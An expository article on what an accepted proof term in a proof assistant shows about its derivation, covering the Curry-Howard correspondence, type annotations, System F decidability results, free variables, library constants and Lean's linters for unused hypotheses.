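# What a machine-checked proof term certifies about the reasoning that produced it

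## Derivations, proof terms and what a checker reads

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Agda, is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it mechanically. The user states a theorem and supplies a proof, which the program accepts or rejects. Mathematicians have used Coq to check a proof of the four-colour theorem, and computer scientists have used it to verify CompCert, a C compiler. In these systems a proof takes the form of a proof term, an expression that looks much like a small program and encodes how the theorem follows from its assumptions. The checker treats a term the same way whether it came from a person, an AI system or a search procedure.

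If the checker works correctly, an accepted term shows that the theorem follows from the assumptions. It is harder to say whether the term also shows anything about the reasoning that led to it, partly because people use "proof" to mean several different things.

A student wants to prove that a implies that b implies a, written a → b → a. The arrow groups to the right, so this means a → (b → a). She draws a truth table, writes a first attempt that proves something else, talks to a friend, and then writes the version she submits. All of this is her reasoning process. The derivation is a tree in which each node applies one rule of a formal system and whose root is the theorem. The proof term is the line of text she types in. Acceptance is the checker's verdict that this term proves this statement from these assumptions. The checker receives only the term, the statement and the assumptions.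 It does not receive the truth table, the conversation or, less obviously, the derivation, so it has to reconstruct a derivation from the term.

### Three rules

The smallest system that shows this is the simply typed lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church published in 1940. Lambda calculus is a notation for functions. λx.M stands for the function that takes an input x and returns M, and M N stands for the result of applying the function M to the input N. In the typed version, each function also carries the type of its input, so λx:A.M accepts only inputs of type A. Types are built from basic types a, b, c and so on, and A → B is the type of functions from A to B.

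A line of a derivation is a judgement, written Γ ⊢ M : A. Here Γ, the context, is a list of named assumptions such as x:a, y:b, and the judgement means that under those assumptions the term M has type A. Sørensen and Urzyczyn, in *Lectures on the Curry-Howard Isomorphism*, state the three rules of the system in essentially this form:

```
variable        Γ, x:A ⊢ x : A


                Γ, x:A ⊢ M : B
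abstraction     --------------------
                Γ ⊢ λx:A.M : A → B


                Γ ⊢ M : A → B    Γ ⊢ N : A
application     --------------------------
                Γ ⊢ M N : B
```

Judgements above a line are premises, and the judgement below it is the conclusion. The variable rule has no premises, so every branch of a derivation starts with it. In the variable and abstraction rules, the name x must not already appear in Γ.

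The typing rules describe how functions ordinarily behave. A variable has the type the context gives it. If M has type B whenever x has type A, then the function from x to M has type A → B. Applying a function of type A → B to an input of type A gives a result of type B. If we erase the terms and read each type as a proposition and each arrow as "implies", these become rules of logic. The variable rule becomes the rule that we may use an assumption. Abstraction becomes assuming A, proving B, and concluding that A implies B. Logicians call this discharging the assumption A, because the conclusion no longer depends on it. Application becomes modus ponens, the inference from "A implies B" and A to B.

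These are the rules for implication in natural deduction, a style of formal proof that Gerhard Gentzen introduced in 1935. Wadler's *Propositions as Types* credits Gentzen with the insight that proof rules should come in pairs, with an introduction rule for proving a statement of a given form and an elimination rule for using one. For implication, abstraction is the introduction rule and application is the elimination rule.

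The derivation of a → b → a takes three steps, and the term grows along with it.

| Rule | Judgement | As a piece of logic |
|---|---|---|
| variable | x:a, y:b ⊢ x : a | Assume a and b. Then a. |
| abstraction | x:a ⊢ λy:b.x : b → a | Assume a. Then b implies a. |
| abstraction | ⊢ λx:a.λy:b.x : a → b → a | With no assumptions, a implies that b implies a. |

The term starts as a single variable. Each abstraction then removes one assumption from the context and puts a λ in front of the term, until the context is empty. The assumption y:b isn't used in the argument, but the formula requires it. As a program, the finished term takes two inputs and returns the first.

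### Running the checker

A checker applies the same rules in the opposite direction, starting from the finished term. Its input is the term λx:a.λy:b.x, an empty context, and the claimed type a → b → a. The outermost symbol is a λ, and abstraction is the only rule whose conclusion has a λ there, so the last step of any derivation of this judgement must have been an abstraction. The checker therefore adds x:a to the context and turns to the rest of the term, λy:b.x. This also begins with a λ, so the checker adds y:b to the context. Only the variable rule applies to the remaining x, so the checker looks x up in the context and finds the type a. The inner function therefore has type b → a, and the whole term has type a → b → a. This matches the claim, so the checker accepts the term.

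Suppose the student's first attempt was λx:a.λy:b.y. The checker would go through the same two abstractions, find that y has type b, and arrive at a → b → b. It would reject the submission, although the term is a valid proof of a → b → b. Once she changes the final y to x, the accepted term contains no trace of the earlier version.

To check an application M N, the checker computes the type of M, which must be an arrow type A → B, then computes the type of N, checks that it is A, and returns B. The proposition A does not appear in the conclusion of the application rule, so someone who saw only the type of M N would have to guess which A the proof had used. The whole term and its context determine A, because they determine the type of M. Every variable gets its type either from the context or from the annotation on its λ, and it follows by induction on the size of the term that no term has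 two types in the same context. Sørensen and Urzyczyn conclude that if a term has a type in a given context, exactly one derivation establishes this, and the term encodes that derivation uniquely.

### The Curry-Howard correspondence

The match between the two readings of these rules is known as the Curry-Howard correspondence. Wadler describes it at three levels. Propositions correspond to types, as in the rules above. Proofs correspond to terms, so each proof of a proposition has a program of the matching type, and vice versa. Simplifying a proof corresponds to running a program. Under this correspondence, a proof that A implies B is a procedure for turning any proof of A into a proof of B, which is how the intuitionists Brouwer, Heyting and Kolmogorov had explained implication decades earlier.

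The match extends beyond implication. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, with a marker indicating which. "For all" and "there exists" require dependent types, which can mention particular objects such as numbers. The languages of modern proof assistants are largely built around these types. A proposition can have many proofs. For example, λx:a.λy:a.x and λx:a.λy:a.y both prove a → a → a, but they differ in which assumption supplies the conclusion.

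The third level needs a definition. Beta-reduction is the step that replaces a term of the form (λx:A.M) N by M[x := N], which is M with N in place of every free occurrence of x. A term is in normal form when no part of it has the shape (λx:A.M) N. For example, let the context contain p:a, so that p stands for a proof of a, and let the goal be b → a. One way to get there is to apply the theorem of the previous pages to p:

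```
(λx:a.λy:b.x) p   reduces to   λy:b.p
```

The checker assigns the type b → a to both terms. The proof on the left introduces an implication by abstraction and immediately eliminates it by application, which proof theorists call a detour. The proof on the right has no detour. It assumes b but uses only p. A reader who receives only λy:b.p cannot tell whether its author used the general theorem.

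Sørensen and Urzyczyn prove that reduction in this calculus never changes a term's type, that every typed term reaches a normal form, and that the normal form does not depend on the order of the steps. Normal forms can be long, because if x occurs five times in M, a reduction step makes five copies of N. Their restricted shape gives a simple argument that some types have no term in the empty context, so a checker's acceptance is informative. A normal form without free variables must begin with a λ, since otherwise it would begin with a free variable. Its type is therefore an arrow type. No term has a basic type such as a in the empty context, because its normal form would have that type too. The system therefore cannot prove an arbitrary proposition without assumptions, and the same argument shows that it cannot prove a contradiction.

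In 1934 Haskell Curry observed that the type of any function, read as a proposition, is provable, and that every provable proposition is the type of some function. He later matched the combinators, the building blocks of his calculus of functions, with the axioms of a logic of implication. For example, the combinator K, which is the function λx.λy.x, matches the axiom a → b → a from the example above. William Howard worked this out for proofs in notes that he circulated privately in 1969 and published in 1980, in a volume in Curry's honour. In *The formulae-as-types notion of construction*, Howard (1969) attributes half of his motivation to Curry and half to William Tait, who had discovered in 1965 how closely simplifying proofs resembles reducing lambda terms. Nicolaas de Bruijn arrived at the idea independently in Automath, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Taylor,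 in *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, also credits Joachim Lambek, Hans Läuchli and Bill Lawvere. Howard's notes directly inspired Per Martin-Löf's type theory and Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet's Calculus of Constructions, which developed into Coq.

### How exact is the match?

Many authors speak of the Curry-Howard isomorphism. An isomorphism is a one-to-one match that preserves structure, and whether there is one here depends on which proofs one pairs with which terms. Taylor thinks the word "overstates the case". He argues that terms may or may not be equal, but mathematicians do not usually ask whether two proofs of a theorem are the same.

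In Howard's own system, the match between derivations and terms is not one-to-one. Besides counterparts of the three rules above, it has three structural rules, which only change the list of assumptions. Thinning (also called weakening) adds an assumption that the proof does not use, permutation changes the order, and contraction merges two copies of an assumption into one. Howard's terms have no symbol for thinning or permutation, so the same term represents the proof before and after such a step. For example, if a derivation has two assumptions, swapping them and then swapping them back makes it two steps longer but leaves its last line and its term unchanged. In his first theorem, Howard accordingly claims only that one can find a term for any given derivation and a derivation for any given term. He does not claim that converting a derivation to a term and back returns the original derivation.

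Murfet and Troiani (2020), in *Gentzen-Mints-Zucker duality*, note that Howard's map from proofs to terms is onto but not one-to-one. They trace this to his vagueness about what counted as a proof. His structural rules belong to sequent calculus, Gentzen's other style of formal proof, while his rule for using an implication belongs to natural deduction. Almost all later authors have removed the ambiguity by taking "proof" to mean a proof in natural deduction. The match is then one-to-one, but Murfet and Troiani consider it close to tautological because natural deduction and lambda calculus are so similar to begin with. In a related correction, Howard reported in a 1979 note that Martin-Löf had soon pointed out to him that his terms for negation and conjunction suited natural deduction but not Gentzen's sequent calculus.

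Even in natural deduction, whether the term or the derivation holds more information depends on how the derivation is written down. One can record the assumptions as a set of propositions, without names. To prove a → a → a in that style, one assumes a, assumes a again (which leaves the set unchanged), concludes a, and discharges the assumption in each of two steps. There is only one such derivation, and Sørensen and Urzyczyn observe that λx:a.λy:a.x and λx:a.λy:a.y both correspond to it. The term therefore holds more information than the derivation in this style, although it holds less in Howard's system.

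In January 2005, Wells (2005), in *terminology for different kinds of proof terms?*, asked the TYPES mailing list, a forum for researchers in type theory, for existing names for the varieties of proof term. He wrote that a proof term generally captures some of the structure of a derivation, "although sometimes quite a bit of the structure is lost". Carl Eastlund was puzzled and replied the same day that, as he understood it, the purpose of proof terms was to capture the entire structure of the derivation. He asked whether people used some of them differently.

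Wells replied two days later with examples involving missing type annotations, unused assumptions and cuts (steps that prove a lemma and then use it), and said there were many more. He wrote that even systems that put a type on every λ typically leave some details of the derivation open. This is compatible with the result that a typed term has exactly one derivation, because that result applies only when the context, annotations and rules are fixed, and each of Wells's examples lets one of them vary.

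## Missing type annotations and free variables

Programmers often leave types out of their code and let the compiler work them out, and one can write proof terms in the same way. In Curry style, the student's proof of a → b → a is simply λx.λy.x. The typing rules stay the same, except that the λ in the conclusion of the abstraction rule no longer carries a type. Wells's reply to Eastlund starts with this term, because it has more than one type:

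```
⊢ λx.λy.x : a → b → a
⊢ λx.λy.x : (c → c) → b → c → c
```

The second judgement has the same derivation as the first, with c → c in place of a.

Every type of λx.λy.x has the form A → B → A, so a → b → a is the most general one and the others come from it by substitution. In the simply typed calculus, every typable term has a most general type, and an algorithm can find it. A reader given λx.λy.x without its statement could therefore work out which family of theorems it proves, but not which one its author meant to prove. A checker does not have to infer the theorem, because it receives the statement along with the term.

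### A type hidden inside a redex

Even the term and the statement together may not determine the derivation. Let the context be y:a, let the statement be a, and let the term be (λx.y)(λz.z). The function λx.y ignores its input and returns y, and here its input is the identity function. For any type B at all, the following is a correct derivation:

```
y:a, z:B ⊢ z : B                    variable
y:a ⊢ λz.z : B → B                  abstraction
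y:a, x:B → B ⊢ y : a                variable
y:a ⊢ λx.y : (B → B) → a            abstraction
y:a ⊢ (λx.y)(λz.z) : a              application
```

B does not appear in the last line and can be any of infinitely many types, so infinitely many derivations share this term and this conclusion. Read as logic, the derivation proves the lemma "B implies B" and then doesn't use it to prove a. B could be the proposition a itself, or an unsolved conjecture unrelated to a. If the author had a particular B in mind, nobody can recover it from the accepted term.

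In *A uniqueness question*, Hindley gave a similar example with no free variables, (λx.λy.y)(λz.z), which proves A → A whatever type z has. The ambiguity comes from a redex, a part of the term with the shape (λx.M) N, to which beta-reduction applies. Hindley noted that a term in normal form, which has no redex, always has a unique derivation once we fix the context and the conclusion.

The proof is a short induction on the size of the term. A normal form is either an abstraction λx.P or a variable applied to some number of arguments, x N₁ … Nₖ, where k may be zero. P and the arguments are again normal forms. (A λ at the left end of a chain of applications would make a redex.)

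Suppose first that the conclusion is Γ ⊢ λx.P : C. Only the abstraction rule can produce it, so C must be an arrow type A → B, and the premise must be Γ, x:A ⊢ P : B. The conclusion determines both A and B. P is smaller than λx.P, so by the induction hypothesis the premise has only one derivation.

Now suppose the conclusion is Γ ⊢ x N₁ … Nₖ : C. The context gives the type of x. Since x takes k arguments and the result has type C, this type must be A₁ → … → Aₖ → C, which determines the type of every argument. By the induction hypothesis, each judgement Γ ⊢ Nᵢ : Aᵢ has only one derivation, and there is only one way to combine these derivations with k applications.

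The argument also shows that every type in the derivation is part of a type in the context or the conclusion, so a proof in normal form cannot contain an unrelated type B. The argument fails for (λx.y)(λz.z) because the leftmost part is a λ-abstraction, and neither the context nor the conclusion gives the type of its input.

Hindley asked whether the derivation is also unique for terms that contain redexes but use every variable they bind. Thierry Coquand sent him a proof that it is in January 1993, and Hindley reported it in *Uniqueness problem answered* (1993). Coquand's proof is by induction on the number of reduction steps to normal form. A term (λx.M) N, where x occurs in M, reduces in one step to M[x := N], which has only one derivation by the induction hypothesis. Because x occurs in M, M[x := N] contains a copy of N, so that derivation fixes the type of N and therefore the type of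 x. In (λx.y)(λz.z), by contrast, x does not occur in the body, and reduction discards λz.z. A hidden type thus requires both a redex and a variable that the term binds but never uses.

### Annotations on bound variables

Church style writes B into the term, which becomes (λx:B → B.y)(λz:B.z). Different choices of B give different terms, and each has exactly one derivation in a given context, by the uniqueness result for annotated terms. The annotations do not make any new theorems provable, because we can copy the types from any derivation of a Curry-style term onto its λs.

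A computer can often fill in the annotations that an author left out. Schubert (2023), in *Second-order unification and functional arity*, explains that each application M N gives rise to an equation between unknown types: the type of M must equal an arrow from the type of N to the type of M N. For (λx.y)(λz.z), let X be the type of x, Z the type of z and R the type of the whole term. The function has type X → a and its input has type Z → Z, so the equation is

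```
X → a  =  (Z → Z) → R
```

Matching the two sides gives X = Z → Z and R = a, but Z can be any type. A program that needs an explicit annotation has to pick a type for Z, and its choice isn't evidence of what the author was thinking.

### Free variables

A Church-style term still depends on the context for the types of its free variables. In λx:a.y the bound variable x has an annotation but the free variable y has none. For every type t, the variable rule gives y:t, x:a ⊢ y : t, and one abstraction then gives

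```
y:t ⊢ λx:a.y : a → t
```

If t is an unsolved conjecture, this judgement is still correct, because it means only that a implies the conjecture under the assumption that the conjecture holds. A reader cannot tell from the term alone whether it assumes something trivial or the statement that needed proof. Wells considered this a more serious gap than the freedom to add unused assumptions to a context. He added that the gap matters little in the simply typed calculus but has drastic consequences for System F, a richer system.

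System F, which Jean-Yves Girard and John Reynolds invented independently, allows quantification over types. If X is a type variable and A is a type, then ∀X.A is also a type. In Church style there are two new kinds of term. ΛX.M is a function that takes a type X as its input, and M [B] is the result of giving such a function the type B. Their rules are:

```
                     Γ ⊢ M : A
generalisation       -----------------        (X not free in Γ)
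                     Γ ⊢ ΛX.M : ∀X.A

                     Γ ⊢ M : ∀X.A
instantiation        ----------------------
                     Γ ⊢ M [B] : A[X := B]
```

In logic, these are the rules for reasoning about all propositions at once. For example, ΛX.ΛY.λx:X.λy:Y.x proves ∀X.∀Y.X → Y → X. Applying it to the types a and b gives a proof of a → b → a, and applying it to c → c and b gives a proof of (c → c) → b → c → c. The two theorems that shared the Curry-style term λx.λy.x now have different proofs.

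How much a computer can reconstruct depends on what we give it. Fujita and Schubert (2013), in *Decidable structures between Church-style and Curry-style*, distinguish three problems. Type checking means deciding whether a given term has a given type in a given context. In type inference, the type is missing, and we must decide whether a suitable one exists. In typability, the context is missing too, and we must decide whether the term has a type in some context. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer.

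The choice between Church and Curry style affects decidability in System F, though not in the simply typed calculus. Curry-style System F drops Λ and the type inputs as well as the annotations on λ, so a term does not show where its author used the rules for ∀. Wells (1999), in *Typability and type checking in System F are equivalent and undecidable*, proved that neither type checking nor typability is decidable for such terms. A program that searches through all derivations would eventually confirm every correct judgement, but it might run forever on an incorrect one. Curry-style System F terms therefore lack a routine check for correctness, which we normally expect formal proofs to have.

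Wells's proof is hard to check. In *The Undecidability of System F Typability and Type Checking for Reductionists*, Dudenhefner reports trying and failing to formalise the main technical device of Wells's proof in Coq. Dudenhefner then found a simpler proof, which Coq accepted.

Which annotations matter most? Fujita and Schubert compare five styles, which differ in whether λ carries a type and in what the term records when it uses a statement of the form ∀X.A:

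| Style | Abstraction | Use of ∀ | Type checking | Type inference | Typability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | λx:A.M | M [B] | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Hole-application | λx:A.M | M [ ] | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Domain-free | λx.M | M [B] | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Type-free | λx.M | M [ ] | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Curry | λx.M | M | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

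The types on λ are the important ones. If they are present, type checking is decidable even with empty brackets, which show that the author supplied a type but not which one. The derivation may still not be unique. Suppose the context contains k : ∀X.(X → X) → a and i : ∀X.X → X. Then k [ ] (i [ ]) has type a, and we may fill the holes with any type B, as long as we use the same type in both, so a checker can accept the term although infinitely many derivations fit it.

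### Schubert's theorem

The top row of the table shows that typability is undecidable even in Church style, when the λs carry types but the free variables do not. Schubert (1996), who calls the problem type inference, announced this result in *2nd-order unification and type inference for Church-style polymorphism*.

A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. In the term

```
λf:(a → a) → b. f (y [a])
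```

y is free. The annotation on f requires y [a] to have type a → a. Four types for y make this true: ∀X.X → X, ∀X.X → a, ∀X.a → X and ∀X.a → a. In all four contexts the whole term has type ((a → a) → b) → b, but the assumptions differ a great deal. It is much easier to supply a proof of ∀X.X → X than a proof of ∀X.X → a, which would let us prove a from any true proposition whatever.

In general, the type of y has the form ∀X.F(X), where F is an unknown function from types to types, and every use of y puts a condition on F. In the example, the condition is F(a) = a → a. A longer term may use y many times, along with other free variables, and all the conditions must hold at once. Solving such equations for unknown functions is called second-order unification, which Warren Goldfarb had already shown to be undecidable. But Schubert could turn equations into terms only when the inputs of the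 unknown functions contained no unknowns, and the existing proofs relied on equations outside this restricted class. He therefore gave a new proof that covers the restricted class, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Church-style term has a type in some context.

If the term has no free variables, the problem disappears because we can run type inference in the empty context. It also disappears if we annotate every occurrence of a variable, writing λx:a.(y:b) instead of λx:a.y. We then collect the annotations on the free variables, check that each variable has the same annotation wherever it occurs, and run type inference in the resulting context. Annotations on bound occurrences are redundant because the λ already gives the variable's type.

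### Fully decorated terms

Healfdene Goguen joined the exchange between Wells and Eastlund to point out that some authors annotate more than variables. In theories with dependent types, he wrote, an annotation on each λ is generally not enough to define models, and he referred Wells to Thomas Streicher's book *Semantics of Type Theory*. A model assigns a mathematical object to each term, starting from the smallest parts. For an application M N it may need to know the type A of the input and the type B of the output, and B may mention the input itself. The term M N displays neither. Goguen used the following terms instead:

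```
Var(x, A)               the variable x, of type A
lambda(x, A, B, M)      the function from x in A to M, where M has type B
App(x, A, B, M, N)      M applied to N, where M takes x in A to a result in B
```

Goguen called these "fully decorated terms" and used them in *A syntactic approach to eta equality in type theory* (2005), which shows that type checking is decidable for type theories that treat λx.M x and M as equal.

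The extra types take up a lot of space. If f takes ten inputs of basic types and returns a result of basic type, the ordinary term f x₁ … x₁₀ consists of eleven variables and no types. In the fully decorated version, the innermost application carries the type of x₁ and the type of a function that still expects nine inputs, the next one out carries the type of x₂ and the type of a function that expects eight, and so on. The ten applications contain 65 occurrences of basic types and the eleven variables add 21, which makes 86. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs, and with twenty inputs it is 271. Dependent types take up even more space because they can contain terms, which need decorations too. A program can save memory by storing each distinct type once and pointing to it wherever it occurs.

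Much of this information is redundant in principle. Coquand mentioned in his letter to Hindley that Streicher's thesis had proved this for a system with dependent types, again by an argument about normal forms. A checker that omits the annotations has to compute them when it needs them, while one that stores them uses more space. Even fully annotated terms do not record the conversion steps that replace one type with an equal one.

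### Free variables that carry their own types

In his 1940 paper, Church labelled every variable, free or bound, with its type, which is more annotation than what we now call Church style uses. His terms therefore did not need a separate context to supply types. This is harder in dependent type theory, because a type can itself contain variables, and those need labels too.

*Pure Type Systems without Explicit Contexts* (Geuvers, Krebbers and colleagues, 2010) presents a system in which a judgement has the form M : A, with no list of assumptions. The supply of free variables is fixed, with infinitely many for each type. If we write y⟨t⟩ for a free variable y labelled with its type t, then λx:a.y becomes λx:a.y⟨t⟩, and its type can only be a → t.

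The labels become nested once types depend on terms. Suppose that A is a type, a is an element of A, P is a property of elements of A, and h is a proof that a has this property. In an ordinary context we would write A:\*, a:A, P:A → \*, h:P a, where \* is the type of types. With labels, a single mention of h becomes

```
h⟨ P⟨A⟨*⟩ → *⟩ a⟨A⟨*⟩⟩ ⟩
```

The label contains everything needed to see that the assumption h makes sense, but it also complicates abstraction. If a term contains h, we cannot bind a while leaving h free, because h is a proof about that particular a. In an ordinary context, the order of the assumptions prevents this mistake. Without contexts, the checker must inspect the labels of all the free variables before each abstraction, and Geuvers and colleagues were still investigating how much computation this would take in practice.

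The system provably has the same well-typed terms as the usual presentation, apart from variable names. A judgement M : A is enough to rebuild an ordinary context containing only the variables in M and A and in their labels. This context doesn't preserve the order in which the proof's author introduced the assumptions, except that a variable must come after any variable its label mentions.

Every type has free variables, so the judgement y⟨A⟩ : A holds for any proposition A, even a false one. When the checker accepts M : A, the reader must therefore also look for free variables in M, each of which is an assumption.

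### Constants and the library behind them

These problems can also arise for a finished theorem in a proof assistant, even though it has no free variables. Its statement and proof are full of names such as "prime", "continuous" or the name of an earlier lemma. These are constants, whose types and definitions come from the surrounding library, and they play much the same role for the checker as free variables in a context. Geuvers and colleagues point out that in real systems the context has one part for global definitions and parameters and another for free variables, and that the definitions are the more significant part.

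The programming interface of Coq's kernel, as they describe it, makes this dependence visible. Anyone can apply any expression to any other, because the function that builds the application does not check types. The kernel checks types when a user asks it to add a named constant to an environment, which holds the constants it has already accepted. It therefore always accepts a constant relative to a particular environment.

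Suppose two libraries each contain a constant called safe and a lemma called all_safe, which proves ∀p. safe p. In one library, safe p means that the program p never writes outside its own memory. In the other, somebody has defined safe p as p = p, perhaps as a placeholder. The term all_safe q proves safe q in both libraries. The term and the statement have the same text in each, and both checkers are right to accept the proof, but only the first theorem shows that q never writes outside its own memory. For this reason, some tools compare the definitions behind a statement before accepting a proof of it.

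The meaning of a constant must not change, even within a single session. HOL4, HOL Light and the other systems of the HOL family do not keep a context for free variables, since each variable already has its type, but they keep a list of definitions and never allow a user to remove one. Otherwise, a user could define c as 0, prove c = 0, delete the definition and define c as 1. If the old theorem were still available, the user could combine it with c = 1 to prove 0 = 1.

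Geuvers and colleagues expected their approach of labelling variables to extend to definitions, but left this for later work. A label for a constant would have to contain its type, its definition, the definitions of all the constants in that definition, and so on down to the basic notions of the system. A term with such labels would contain a large part of the library. Without them, somebody has to find an environment in which the term makes sense. Sacerdoti Coen studied this problem for libraries spread over several computers, in work that led to the proof assistant Matita. He found that combining two environments can cause trouble when the system imposes global constraints, for example on the levels into which it sorts types to avoid paradoxes.

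## Unused assumptions

The student's annotated term λx:a.λy:b.x proves a → b → a from no assumptions. In his reply to Eastlund, Wells pointed out that it proves the same statement in the context {z:c}, whatever c is:

```
⊢ λx:a.λy:b.x : a → b → a
z:c ⊢ λx:a.λy:b.x : a → b → a
```

Annotations don't help here, because z does not occur in the term and so there is nothing to annotate. The step from the first judgement to the second is weakening, which Howard called thinning. The second judgement is a weaker claim, because it covers only the case where c holds. As a rule, weakening looks like this:

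```
               Γ ⊢ M : A
weakening      ------------------      (z not in Γ)
               Γ, z:C ⊢ M : A
```

Weakening, the rule that adds an unused assumption, leaves the proof term unchanged. *What is the meaning of proofs?* (Ayhan, 2023) gives the rule in this form for a sequent calculus with terms.

Even if we know the context, the term doesn't show where in the derivation the weakening took place. Suppose that the variable rule is only x:A ⊢ x : A, with nothing else in the context, so that every unused assumption has to enter by weakening. (The order of the assumptions doesn't matter here.) One derivation adds z:c near the start:

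```
x:a ⊢ x : a                            variable
x:a, y:b ⊢ x : a                       weakening with y:b
z:c, x:a, y:b ⊢ x : a                  weakening with z:c
z:c, x:a ⊢ λy:b.x : b → a              abstraction
z:c ⊢ λx:a.λy:b.x : a → b → a          abstraction
```

Another adds it at the end:

```
x:a ⊢ x : a                            variable
x:a, y:b ⊢ x : a                       weakening with y:b
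x:a ⊢ λy:b.x : b → a                   abstraction
⊢ λx:a.λy:b.x : a → b → a              abstraction
z:c ⊢ λx:a.λy:b.x : a → b → a          weakening with z:c
```

Two more derivations put the step elsewhere, and all four end in the same judgement with the same term. The three-rule system has no such choice, because its variable rule allows any extra assumptions from the start. Each context then has just one derivation, with z:c on every line.

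Two number theorists could arrive at the two derivations through quite different work and still submit the same term. One spends a month trying to derive the result from an unproved conjecture c and ends up with an argument that never uses it. The other proves the result without having heard of c.

If z does not occur in M, we can delete z:c from every line of the derivation, along with any weakening step that introduced it, and what remains is a correct derivation. (With dependent types, z must also not occur in the conclusion or in the type of another assumption.) The first number theorist has therefore proved the theorem outright, even if she still thinks of it as conditional on c.

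### Discharged but unused

Suppose she states the conjecture as a hypothesis of her theorem. One more abstraction gives

```
⊢ λz:c.λx:a.λy:b.x : c → a → b → a
```

Now the term does show that the assumption was unused, because it contains a λz with no z after it. Logicians call this a vacuous discharge, meaning that the abstraction rule removes an assumption that no branch of the derivation used. The student's own λy:b is another example.

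A vacuous discharge always comes with a stronger theorem. If λy:b.M proves b → A and y does not occur in M, then M alone proves A. An unused assumption does not appear in the term while it is only part of the context, but anyone can find it once the author has made it a hypothesis of the theorem.

### Assumptions without labels

When assumptions have no names, a term can hold more information than the derivation, as it did for a → a → a. To prove p → (p → p ∧ p), we assume p twice, combine the two assumptions into p ∧ p, and discharge them one after the other:

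```
      p     p
      --------
       p ∧ p
    -------------
     p → p ∧ p
  ------------------
   p → (p → p ∧ p)
```

Nothing in this tree shows which p each step discharges. In a term we have to decide. If we write ⟨M,N⟩ for the pair of M and N, the candidates include λx.λy.⟨x,y⟩ and λy.λx.⟨x,y⟩. These are different terms, since renaming the bound variables turns the second into λx.λy.⟨y,x⟩. Ayhan notes that the two derivations would look identical without their terms, and explains the difference by how each one generalises:

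```
λx.λy.⟨x,y⟩ : A → (B → A ∧ B)
λy.λx.⟨x,y⟩ : B → (A → A ∧ B)
```

When A and B are both p, the two statements are the same. If a single step may discharge both assumptions, making the other discharge vacuous, then λx.λy.⟨x,x⟩ and λx.λy.⟨y,y⟩ also fit the tree, so four terms share it.

Textbooks usually number the assumptions to prevent this ambiguity. The Open Logic Project's *Converting Derivações to Proof Terms*, from a free textbook on logic, turns the numbers into variables and requires assumptions discharged at the same step to get the same variable. The labels therefore determine the term's bound variables, which would otherwise be up to whoever writes the term.

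In *On the Expressive Power of Schemes*, Dowek and Jiang (2023) built a calculus in which hypotheses have no names and each type A has only one variable, ⟨A⟩. The terms λx:A.λy:A.x and λx:A.λy:A.y, which differ only in which hypothesis they use, become a single scheme, λ_A λ_A ⟨A⟩. Applied to two proofs t and u of A, this scheme may reduce to either one. Both prove A, so the theorem still holds, but the scheme does not determine which proof results.

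Dowek and Jiang also give two terms that show what the names add. In the lambda calculus, (λf.λx.f)(λx.x) reduces to λx.λy.y, and λx.((λg.λz.g y)(λy.x)) reduces to λx.λz.x. Without names, both end up as λ_A λ_A ⟨A⟩, and only someone who knew where the scheme came from could tell which λ bound its variable. In this sense a bound variable's name preserves a small piece of the proof's history. Dowek and Jiang still think the lambda calculus makes proof reduction deterministic "in a somewhat artificial way".

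Unlabelled hypotheses are useful when a program searches for proofs. In propositional logic, only finitely many propositions can matter for a given goal, so there are finitely many sets of hypotheses to try. *2-or-more approximation for intuitionistic logic* (2014), a post from the programming-language research group Gallium, explains that a set doesn't contain enough information to determine whether a type has exactly one term. That requires knowing how many times each hypothesis is available, and the number could grow without limit. The post announces a proof about a compromise that records only whether a hypothesis is available zero times, once, or at least twice.

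### Occurrence and need

If a hypothesis does not occur in a term, the deletion argument shows that the theorem holds without it. It is tempting to reason the other way too, and to conclude that a hypothesis which does occur was needed. Let the context contain h:b, and let M be a proof of A in which neither h nor y occurs. Then

```
(λy:b.M) h   reduces to   M
```

The term on the left contains h, but only as the input to a function that ignores it. One reduction step removes h, and the resulting term still proves A. The hypotheses that occur in a term are therefore only an upper bound on those the proof depends on.

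We can often tighten the bound by reducing the term to normal form, since reduction may remove free variables and never adds new ones. But the normal form gives information only about this one proof. For example, in the context h:a, the term λx:a.h is in normal form and uses h to prove a → a, although λx:a.x proves the same statement without any assumptions.

No program can always determine whether a hypothesis is dispensable. Any statement A has a trivial proof if A itself is added as a hypothesis, and that hypothesis is dispensable exactly when A is provable without it. Such a program could therefore decide whether an arbitrary statement is provable, which is impossible for the logics of Lean and Rocq. Practical tools look for occurrences of the hypothesis instead.

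### Linters for unused hypotheses

A linter is a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code, including code that the checker has accepted. In Lean, the hypotheses of a theorem are the arguments of a function, so an unused hypothesis is a vacuous λ. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis, 2020) describes a linter that looks for unused arguments in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. For each argument of a theorem or definition, it tests whether the argument appears in a later argument, in the statement or in the body. It checks the statement because a theorem about a number n needs n as an argument even if the proof never mentions it. Van Doorn and colleagues call unnecessary arguments a very common beginner's mistake, and Lean contributes to it by inserting some parameters automatically.

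The unusedArguments linter reads the full term that Lean constructs from the user's text. In the Lean Zulip thread *unusedArguments linter not referencing nolints* (Pechersky, 2022), a contributor found that the linter flagged his definition of the combinator K, λx.λy.x, whose second argument is unused on purpose. He had marked the argument with an underscore, Lean's usual sign for this, but the linter ignores names. Mario Carneiro, a Lean developer, advised him to disable the linter for that definition.

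Lean also has a built-in linter that warns users about unused variables as they write. The documentation in *Unused variable Linter* shows with an example why the linter cannot rely on the text alone. A user can define a function with an argument x and write only "by assumption" as its body, which tells Lean to find a suitable assumption. The text never mentions x again, but the finished term is fun x => x. The linter therefore inspects the term before Lean binds its variables. This isn't enough for variables introduced in the middle of such a proof, so an optional, slower analysis treats a variable as used if it occurs in any of the intermediate states that Lean recorded, which the documentation calls an overapproximation.

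Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) write in *Growing Mathlib* that the linter helps to catch "free" generalisations, where a hypothesis that seemed necessary turns out to be superfluous. In ordinary programs, its warnings more often reveal a bug, such as a reference to the wrong variable.

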